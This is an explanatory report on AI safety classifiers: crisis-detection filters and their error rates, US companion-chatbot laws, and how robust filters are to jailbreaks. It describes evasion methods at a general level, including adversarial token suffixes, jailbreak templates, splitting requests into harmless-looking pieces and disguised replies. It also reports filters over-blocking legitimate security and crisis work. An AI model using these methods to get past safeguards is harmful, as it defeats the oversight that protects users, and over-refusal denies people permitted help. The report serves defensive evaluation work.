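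Nelson and colleagues tested only single messages in English. They note that filters tend to fail more often in longer conversations, so theirs may perform worse there. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it, and two of those eight labelled the company's test set. Any blind spot they have could therefore affect both the filter and the labels, and the test would not reveal it. Nelson and colleagues call for red-teaming, adversarial testing and validation on patient data before anyone uses the filter in healthcare.

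You can't tell from a single pair of figures whether a filter is bad at recognising crises or has a high threshold. Farinhas and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing filters across all thresholds. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen unsafe turn a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. They also report the share of safe turns each filter flags (its false alarm rate) when its threshold is set to catch 90% or 95% of unsafe turns. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.

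| Filter | AUROC | False alarm rate at 90% sensitivity | False alarm rate at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

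MindGuard performs best, and its smaller version beats an OpenAI model 30 times its size. The best general-purpose filter, Llama Guard 3 8B, is closer to MindGuard than the Verily comparison might suggest. One likely reason is that Farinhas and colleagues gave the general-purpose filters MindGuard's categories and a few examples, whereas Nelson and colleagues tested theirs with the built-in categories. An operator who can't train a filter may get much of the benefit by giving a good general-purpose one specific categories and examples.

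At 90% sensitivity, MindGuard 8B still raises about half as many false alarms as Llama Guard 3 8B, roughly 34 compared with 72 on this test set. But the set has only about 42 unsafe turns, so the difference between 90% and 95% sensitivity is two messages. Sword Health also ran the test conversations with its own chatbot, so MindGuard may do worse elsewhere.

### False alarms at realistic base rates

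Half of the messages in Verily's test set are crises, a higher share than any real chatbot receives. Nelson and colleagues therefore estimated that if 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of the flags from Verily's filter would be correct. The share of crises may be much lower on a general chatbot. The table shows how the filter would classify a million messages at two base rates, first with the error rates from Verily's test set and then with those from the NVIDIA set.

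| Base rate and error rates | Crises | Crises caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, Verily set | 20,000 | 19,800 | 7,840 | 72% |
| 0.1%, Verily set | 1,000 | 990 | 7,992 | 11% |
| 2%, NVIDIA set | 20,000 | 19,640 | 138,180 | 12% |
| 0.1%, NVIDIA set | 1,000 | 982 | 140,859 | 0.7% |

The number of false alarms barely changes with the base rate, because almost all the messages are harmless either way.

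The last row is probably too pessimistic for a general chatbot, where most harmless messages are about topics like recipes or code and look nothing like a crisis. A mental health app is closer to the third row, since many of its harmless messages are about distress. Neither test set can resolve this, because 900 harmless messages are too few to measure specificity precisely enough. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity of Verily's filter runs from 0.984 to 0.996, which at a base rate of 0.1% means about 4,000 to 16,000 false alarms per million messages.

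The share of true flags is also a poor way to choose between filters. At a base rate of 2% on Verily's test set, about 90% of the flags from OpenAI's model are true, a higher share than for Verily's filter, but only because OpenAI's model flags so little. It would miss more than 11,000 of the 20,000 crises.

The base rate matters for the threshold too. Lowering MindGuard 8B's threshold to raise its sensitivity from 90% to 95% also raises the false alarm rate from 3.1% to 5.4%. If 3.7% of messages are unsafe, as in the test set, the lower threshold adds about 12 false alarms for each extra crisis caught. If 0.1% are unsafe, it adds about 460. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the filter shows a banner, but not if it triggers a more intrusive response.

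### Responding to a flag

A flag can lead the system to show crisis resources, change how the chatbot replies, or bring in a person. These responses differ in how much they help and how much harm they do when the flag is wrong. Farinhas and colleagues warn that needless escalation in a therapeutic conversation can damage trust and make people less willing to say what they feel. Someone who describes an old trauma for the first time and gets a hotline number in reply may conclude that the subject is off limits.

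Changing the chatbot's reply is the least conspicuous response to a flag. When Farinhas and colleagues tested MindGuard with a chatbot attached, a flag triggered an instruction telling the chatbot to address the risk, and the conversation continued. The chatbot might then ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. If the flag was wrong, the user only has to answer a caring question. This response therefore suits hints, where the filter is least certain, but it depends on the chatbot following the instruction well.

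Connecting the user with a person probably helps most. In what clinicians call a warm handoff, they personally connect a patient with the next person who will help, instead of just passing on a number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But as of early 2026, they knew of no AI company that directly connected suicidal users with human support or alerted the police about them.

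Nelson and colleagues consider human reviewers essential for Verily's filter, both to remove false alarms and to ensure people at risk get suitable help. At a base rate of 0.1%, the filter would produce about 9,000 flags per million messages. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 300 hours. A clinic with a few thousand patients could review its own flags, but the operator of a general chatbot with millions of users would struggle to do so. Someone in danger may also need help before a reviewer reads their message.

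Anthropic relies on its banner. According to the company's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and whether they use its resources doesn't affect their account. The helplines come from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory, and the safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. Anthropic sends neither organization anything from the conversation. The company says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it, which amounts to choosing a low threshold.

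After the banner appears, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. This keeps it from becoming a nuisance, but a false alarm can block a real one. If a user triggers the banner by discussing a sad novel and writes an hour later that they want to die, no new banner will appear. Claude may still offer help in its reply, because Anthropic trains it to refer people in distress to human support. A better design might let a more serious message override the pause.

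A banner also relies on the person in distress to take the next step. Many people in crisis avoid helplines for the reasons described earlier, so the chatbot's own reply matters more for them.

### What the law requires

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require operators to detect users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to crisis services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the others take effect in 2027. Connecticut's may take effect sooner, since Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives its date as October 1, 2026.

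New York's law came first, in November 2025. It requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. But the law doesn't define an expression of self-harm, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out, so operators have to decide for themselves what counts as one. MindGuard's taxonomy tries to settle the same question.

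The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a hotline or crisis text line if they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must publish details of the protocol and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

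The California law therefore covers both what users write and what the chatbot replies. MindGuard and Verily's filter only check what users write, so they could trigger the referral but couldn't stop a harmful reply. To stop harmful replies, the operator needs to filter the chatbot's output or train the chatbot well, preferably both.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further by requiring the chatbot to provide additional intervention if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. The operator must design that intervention with "clinical best practices and expertise". An operator that pauses its hotline banner after the first flag would still need to keep the filter running to detect whether the user continues to express suicidal thoughts.

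A filter can test well and still miss cases that these laws cover. California's duty to refer applies whenever a user expresses suicidal ideation, which could well include the passive thoughts that MindGuard sometimes treats as safe. Washington's law also covers eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Eating disorders are among Verily's categories but not MindGuard's. One solution is to set a low threshold for showing crisis resources and a higher one for more intrusive responses, and to add a separate check for any category the main filter leaves out.

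Whether a law applies to a general chatbot depends on the state. California's definition excludes systems used only for purposes such as customer service, but covers those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, which could include a general chatbot that people confide in. Oregon's definition is narrower because its requirements include that the system ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. Tobey and colleagues list five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, whose laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as business tools.

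The rules are still changing. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that California's governor signed another set of bills in September 2026, including limits on children's chatbot sessions.

Neither California nor Oregon sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum number of false alarms. Both require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, starting in July 2027 in California. An operator whose filter often flags sad song lyrics could report the same total as one with thousands of users in danger, so the total will be hard to interpret without the number of users, the number of missed crises and the share of referrals that went to people who needed them.

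## Building a filter for people who try to defeat it

A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests would be very good if everyone sent each request once. Adversaries keep trying, as in the earlier example of 20 requests. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a filter misses 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A filter that misses 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who automates the work can send 1,000 requests and raise it back to about 63%.

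Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be too pessimistic. Sending the same message 100 times to a filter that always gives it the same score works no better than sending it once. The formula can also be far too optimistic, because a serious attacker uses an adaptive attack, revising each attempt based on how the filter handled earlier ones. A test on a fixed list of old attacks can't measure how well the filter resists adaptive attacks.

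The operator can also limit $n$. Suppose it suspends an account after five blocked requests. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt then has about a 5% chance of success before losing the account, and needs 20 accounts to get back to 63%. If a weapons project requires eight separate answers, each obtained by trial and error, the attacker should expect nearly 800 blocks and about 160 suspended accounts. Staff who monitor for similar requests from many new accounts have a good chance of noticing this pattern. But once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the remaining answers trigger few or no further blocks.

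Account limits can also suspend harmless users. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, someone who sends 100 requests a day gets a false flag about every 20 days, and a lifetime limit of five flags would suspend them after about three months. False flags are also concentrated among certain users, so a virologist would reach the limit much sooner than a poet. It makes more sense to count flags within a short period and have a person review the account before closing it.

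### Fifteen filters under attack

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) measured how much less effective filters become when someone tries to get past them. Bassani and Sanchez, both at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 models that anyone can download, including 13 purpose-built filters and two set-ups of the general-purpose model Mistral 7B. They used 100 plainly unsafe prompts, with 100 safe ones as a control.

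They changed the prompts in two broad ways. Some changes altered only how a request was written, using spelling mistakes, disguised keywords, ciphers or indirect language. Others added material intended to mislead the model, such as jailbreak templates, fictional scenes, computer code, or short strings of characters found by a search program.

Adding a single token (a word or piece of a word) made the filters miss unsafe prompts 44.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 8% for the most resistant filter to 97% for the least. With four added tokens, every filter missed at least 81% of them.

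These results are for an attacker who has access to the filter's internal calculations. The search program uses them to find the tokens, which is easy with a downloaded model and much harder with one that a company keeps private. Bassani and Sanchez also didn't test whether a chatbot would have answered the prompts that got through.

A filter that scores well on ordinary messages can still miss many adversarial ones, as Llama Guard 3 8B did. This Meta filter came fairly close to MindGuard at recognising people in crisis, and it accounted for 56% of downloads of such filters by February 2025. Of 100 unsafe prompts, it missed 1 in their original form, 32 when Bassani and Sanchez rewrote them indirectly, and 54 with one added token.

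Across 84 jailbreak templates, it missed 10% of unsafe prompts on average, but it missed all of them when the attacker could choose the best template for each prompt. The formula for repeated attempts predicts almost exactly this, since $1 - 0.9^{84}$ is 99.99%. An operator who saw only the 10% average would badly underestimate the risk.

IBM's four Granite Guardian models looked much stronger, missing at most 5% of unsafe prompts with spelling mistakes, even when the attacker picked the most effective kind of mistake. But one of them also flagged between 40% and 62% of safe prompts with spelling mistakes, up from 3% without mistakes, and the other three flagged between 7% and 27%. The models seem to have partly learned to treat odd-looking text as dangerous, which helps explain why they missed so few unsafe prompts.

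They may also have learned particular attacks instead of the general idea behind them. With one set of fictional-scene templates, the Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts. When Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the template without changing its logic, as an adversary routinely would, the same models missed between 29% and 98%.

The study covers only English prompts and mostly models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and it leaves out commercial moderation services. Because it uses just 100 very explicit unsafe prompts, it is better at exposing a filter's weaknesses than at showing that a filter is robust. Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating their good results as evidence of general robustness.

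### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an attempt to build a filter that withstands deliberate attacks. The company described the first version in January 2025. Its developers started with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the filter should allow and block. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. The developers used the rules to generate artificial training examples, and trained one filter for users' messages and another for the chatbot's replies. They then paid people to try to break the filters.

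Written rules suit this problem because a developer can't wait until it has collected many real attempts to build weapons. If testers find a gap, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter. Anthropic used the same method to narrow Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. It rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new data.

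Anthropic reports that the 2025 version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public contest to break it found one universal jailbreak.

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split harmful material into harmless-looking pieces and have the chatbot put them together. They could also get the chatbot to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output filter did not receive.

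Such disguises often make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, it answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, but 49% and 32% under two of the attacks. Spammers have the same problem when they disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. But the gap between 49% and 32% suggests that attackers can search for disguises that reduce the chatbot's accuracy less, and Cunningham and colleagues expect them to.

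### The 2026 version

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a version that replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which processes both sides of the conversation and so detects disguised replies more easily. It needed 50% more computation than the old pair of filters because a larger model now had to check everything the chatbot wrote.

To reduce compute, they built a cascade. A small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter, which decides whether to block them. Since the small filter can't refuse anything by itself, many false alarms are acceptable. OpenAI was already using a cascade in 2025. Its fast filter identified anything related to biology and sent it on for closer inspection.

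Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the cheap filter with a linear probe, which makes use of calculations the chatbot has already done. As a chatbot processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent the conversation so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights, and $b$ is a constant. The higher $z_t$ is, the more likely the exchange is to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate filter needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

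Training the probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe must produce a score at every token. A dangerous answer may open with a perfectly harmless introduction, and a simple training method would penalise the probe for calling that introduction harmless. Cunningham and colleagues first average the score over 16 tokens, so that one strange word can't trigger a flag. They then weight the training error at each position by

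$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Positions where the probe strongly suspects harm get most of the weight, and the harmless introduction gets almost none. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises any passage that the probe confidently calls harmful. That is useful because a single flag during a reply is enough to stop it.

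In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%.

A probe makes the adversary's job harder because it reads the chatbot's activations. A disguise that fools a separate filter must still leave the request clear enough for the chatbot to answer, and the activations may then reveal what the user wants even when the text doesn't. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the larger separate filter. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them helped.

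But nobody wrote those 7,000 exchanges in response to this probe, so red-teaming of the complete system is better evidence. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

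| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

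There is little doubt that the new system uses far less computation. The change in refusals depends on which earlier design is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of requests for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the new one. The old design in the table is a later rebuild that refused 0.073%, so the drop from there is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. These figures come from different periods and sometimes different chatbots, so such small gaps may not mean much.

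The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that elicited answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. If the system were as easy to break as the old design, testers would find between three and four vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Across the three newer designs, they found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence that evaluating both sides of the conversation helps.

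A rate per query also depends on who is sending the queries. Nobody in the reward programme found a way to get all eight answers from the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside it did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the conditions between campaigns, replacing four of the eight questions and restructuring the rewards before testing the last two designs.

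The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. That is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but less than a week's work for someone who is paid to do it. An attacker also doesn't always have to beat the classifier itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary software bugs in the surrounding system worked as jailbreaks.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic also used a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. The model's filters let through only requests that look very clearly safe, so they block many that are probably harmless.

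A lower threshold helps against disguises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful request scores 0.9 in plain words and that the best disguise an attacker can find lowers its score by 0.5. The disguised request scores 0.4, so it passes a filter with a threshold of 0.7, but a filter with a threshold of 0.3 still catches it. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

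A wide margin also limits the damage from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour. Anthropic explains that a user who gets past the filter may only reach something that was unlikely to be dangerous anyway. People can therefore disagree about whether a bypass matters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

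A similar dispute had larger consequences that month. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration code. By Anthropic's account, the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms in everyday coding and debugging.

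Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for such findings. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what other tools already offer gets the lowest rating.

The company divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. The examples and intended treatment in the table date from July 2026.

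| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | Cost to legitimate defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all | Some, since defenders regularly use a few of these techniques, such as evading security software |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify users | High, since this is daily work for many security professionals |
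| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | Unpredictable refusals of mostly defensive work |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow | False alarms only |

High-risk dual use is the hardest category because the legitimate and criminal versions can look identical. A penetration tester breaks into a company's network with the company's permission, but the filter can't check whether that permission is real. If the filter accepted claims of authorisation, attackers would make them too. So Anthropic blocks the work for general users and runs verification programmes for people who can show who they are. Verification relies on better evidence than the filter has, but an independent researcher may struggle to get through it.

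False alarms also occurred in the benign category. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 passed routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. This was one person's early experience, but incident response is on Anthropic's list of work the filter should allow.

The cost of such a false alarm is an interruption and usually a weaker answer, which matters most for difficult security work.

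### Results on later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a cyber filter that, like the final design above, uses a probe followed by a classifier. The developers started with examples of harmful exchanges and added versions that resembled the jailbreaks they were most worried about. They then repeatedly attacked the filter with automated red-teamers and trained it on the results. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

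The new filter achieved the maximum score on Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests. By itself, this is as weak a sign of robustness to attack as Llama Guard's 99% on unmodified prompts. Anthropic also tests the filter with an adaptive attacker, a language model without safety training that gets 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker learns when the filter has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. To succeed, it must complete a concrete task, such as a working ransomware attack in an isolated test environment, and a program checks whether it did. On this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

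Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero out of 100 is a strong result, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon.

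Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required reproducing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had divided the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Four of these led to a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic doesn't regard these as serious failures, and expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help. That may be right, but it isn't based on a measured comparison. These cases also show a limit of any filter that classifies one conversation at a time. If every conversation is acceptable by itself, a stricter threshold only blocks more acceptable conversations. Detecting the plan requires monitoring across conversations, and perhaps across companies.

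*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) also supports the emphasis on adaptive testing. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the models' responses. The study covers ten categories of harm, so its results reflect the models' own training as well as their filters.

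Anthropic has meanwhile tried to make its filter interfere less with defenders' work. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers without the source code would need more often. It also blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable, and will keep it while it works on the filter's accuracy.

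Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the company is keeping strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology for general users. Organisations can apply for Mythos, the version of the same model for vetted users, through recently expanded verification programmes.

### The same choices for someone in distress

A wide margin combined with a flat refusal would serve people in distress badly. MindGuard 8B wrongly flags 5.4% of safe messages when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unsafe ones. If each flag ended the conversation, and false alarms were independent, a person who sent 20 safe messages would have a 67% chance of being cut off. At the higher threshold that catches 90% of unsafe messages, the chance would still be 47%. False alarms probably cluster in the most painful conversations, so fewer people would be cut off, but they would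 tend to be the ones who most needed to talk.

Treating odd-looking text as suspicious does similar harm. Few people have a good reason to disguise a question about pathogens, so a filter that takes disguise as a warning sign there will wrongly block few people. But people in distress often type badly, so a filter that behaved like the Granite Guardian models could block someone asking for help because of their spelling errors.

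Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. But a suicidal person can still come to harm while using a weaker model, which may also respond less skilfully to their distress. Suspending accounts is even worse, because someone in distress who returns every evening and triggers the filter each time looks like a persistent attacker if you only count flags.

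An exchange classifier is useful for both sincere users and adversaries. The probe uses little enough compute to run on every message, so an operator could train another one to recognise distress. But averaging scores over 16 tokens might work less well for distress than for dangerous procedures, which run for many sentences. The only sign of a crisis may be a few words in a long message about something else.

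The definition of success would also have to change. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as high-risk only if it answers more than five of eight questions, which is reasonable for weapons because building one takes many steps. They also find that disguises make a chatbot worse at difficult science, which is reassuring when the concern is weapons. But one simple answer may be enough for a person who wants to hurt themselves, so a filter could pass 1,700 hours of this kind of red-teaming and still fail to protect that person.

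## Reading what a filter is not designed to do

Many operators download or rent filters instead of building them, so they have to work out from the documentation what each filter will miss. The main document is usually a model card, a page where the developer describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. The developer may also publish an announcement, a research paper and example code. These documents can be inconsistent, and an operator who reads only one may misunderstand what the filter does.

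### Five kinds of limit

A filter can be limited in which harms it covers, which side of the conversation and how many turns it checks, which languages and groups of people it works for, and how well it resists deliberate evasion.

Developers usually list the harms a filter covers, but lists that look similar can differ in what they include. Verily's filter has a category for eating disorders, and MindGuard has none. NOPE, a company that sells safety tools for AI applications, puts eating disorders under "self-neglect" in its crisis filter, NOPE Edge. An operator who only looks for the word "self-harm" would think the three filters cover the same harms.

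A filter can also only act on text it receives. The model card *ModernBERT-TR Guardrail*, from ytu-ce-cosmos, describes a small Turkish filter that scores users' messages but not the chatbot's replies. Similarly, a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect that someone has been getting worse for an hour.

A filter's limits on language and population depend on its test data as well as its training data. NeuralTrust explains in the model card for *prompt-guard-oss-small*, another small filter, that it aimed for a 1% false alarm rate on its own validation data and doesn't guarantee that rate elsewhere. An operator whose users write differently from the people in that data has to measure the rate again.

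To judge how well a filter resists deliberate evasion, the operator needs to know who tried to get past it, what they knew about it and how many attempts they had. The operator can't learn this from a good score on slang or indirect wording.

Some limits appear only in the example code. NeuralTrust's code cuts off each message after 512 tokens, so an operator has to split longer ones. NOPE trained Edge on one block of text at a time, so to check a conversation, the operator pastes all of it into a single message. One of NOPE's sample server settings allows 2,048 tokens in total. If a conversation doesn't fit, the operator has to raise the limit and test the result, or decide what to leave out.

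### Non-goals, weaknesses and untested limits

Phrases such as "not designed to" and "out of scope" mark a non-goal. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, for example, recommends using the filter to classify content against a written policy, and not as the core of a product. "Not validated" marks a lack of evidence. NOPE writes that it has not validated Edge for all languages, so Edge may work well in Portuguese, but nobody has shown that it does. A developer may also admit to a known weakness, with or without quantifying it.

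The operator should test an untested limit, measure how large a known weakness is, and use another component to handle a non-goal, even if the filter happens to do well outside its scope today. The developer has no reason to preserve that performance and could lose it in the next version without considering the change a fault.

If the documentation doesn't mention a limit, the operator knows nothing about it either way. It would be a mistake to read the omission as a promise that the filter copes, or to read it as a non-goal and tell others that the developer never meant the filter to cope.

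### Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail

Mila (2026) announced an early version of its Suicide Prevention Guardrail on July 9, together with ROOST, a nonprofit that publishes open-source safety tools. The guardrail is a small language model that anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer processor. Mila and ROOST disclose most of its limits, but an operator has to read two announcements to find them.

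ROOST and Mila differ in how they describe the harms that Mila's guardrail covers. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the filter detects replies that encourage suicide or related self-harm, and replies that give instructions for suicide. Mila's press release adds replies that "fail to handle youth mental health risk with appropriate care". Suppose a teenager writes that she wants to die, and the chatbot offers to help with her homework. That reply ignores the risk, but it doesn't encourage suicide or explain how to do it. ROOST's description is more technical, so an operator should assume that the guardrail would pass this reply until a test shows otherwise.

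The guardrail reads only the chatbot's replies, one at a time. It therefore classifies "Yes, that sounds like a good plan" as harmless, whatever the user proposed. It also can't trigger the helpline referral that California requires, because it doesn't read users' messages. Checking replies does give some protection against disguised requests, since disguising a question doesn't necessarily disguise the answer.

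ROOST plans later versions that will read users' messages, follow longer conversations and work in several languages. An operator can read such a plan as a list of what the July version lacks. ROOST also says the method behind the guardrail can be adapted to other languages, but that doesn't mean the current model works in them.

The main test result is an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples that the developers had kept out of training. F1 combines recall with precision, which is another name for positive predictive value:

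$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If half of the 1,200 examples were harmful, this score would fit a filter that missed six harmful replies and raised six false alarms.

That is an excellent result on this test set, but real replies may be harder to classify. The test examples were synthetic, like the training data, so the two probably resemble each other. IBM's self-harm detector had the same advantage in its first test and then did much worse on real chatbot logs. ROOST acknowledges that the developers still need to check the guardrail against real chatbot output. Even with the same error rates, a service where one reply in 10,000 is harmful would get about 100 false alarms for every harmful reply caught. Operators can adjust the balance between misses and false alarms, but they need realistic data to do it well.

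The developers also wrote a smaller set of indirect and coded cases by hand, and the guardrail's recall on these was about 89%. ROOST's announcement doesn't give the size of this set. If it had 45 harmful cases and the guardrail caught 40, the true recall could be from about 77% to 95%.

Neither result measures resistance to deliberate evasion, because the examples were fixed in advance. Neither announcement lists such resistance as a non-goal, and Mila includes people who try to work around safeguards among its reasons for building the tool. ROOST refers readers to the guardrail's model card for its limitations. Since the announcements report no test of the guardrail against adversaries, an operator should look there for an explicit statement about adversarial use before relying on it for that purpose.

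### What other developers rule out

| Filter | Harms covered | Text it reads | Turns | Language and population | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mila's guardrail | Encouragement of suicide or related self-harm, and instructions for suicide | Chatbot's replies | One | Multilingual versions planned | No adaptive attack in the announcements |
| NOPE Edge | Nine types, including suicide, violence, abuse and stalking | A user's message, or a conversation pasted in as one block | One block of text | Not validated for all populations, languages or cultures | Not mentioned on the card |
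| MindGuard | Self-harm and harm to others | User's messages | The conversation so far, with worse results on short ones | Tested on patients played by psychologists | Preset scenarios only |

In its list of "non-claims" for Edge, NOPE states that the filter is not a medical device or a crisis service and has no clinical validation. NOPE also warns that Edge will miss some people in genuine crisis, and that nobody should intervene based on a flag alone. The list makes clear what an operator must not do with a flag, but it doesn't help the operator work out which people Edge is likely to miss.

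NOPE tells operators preparing text to keep slang, emojis and casual spelling, because these carry emotion, and to remove invisible characters and decorative fonts. This removal would undo a few simple disguises, but NOPE presents it as ordinary cleaning, so operators shouldn't treat it as a claim that Edge resists evasion.

Sword Health's *MindGuard-4B*, the card for the smaller MindGuard filter, states that the filter performs worse on short contexts and single prompts. The training data may explain this. According to Farinhas and colleagues, the simulated conversations averaged about 19 turns, so the filter mostly learned from messages that followed earlier turns. Some messages are ambiguous without that context. Sword Health gives the example "She pushes me, so I push her back", which can be a sign of elder abuse but could also describe a game.

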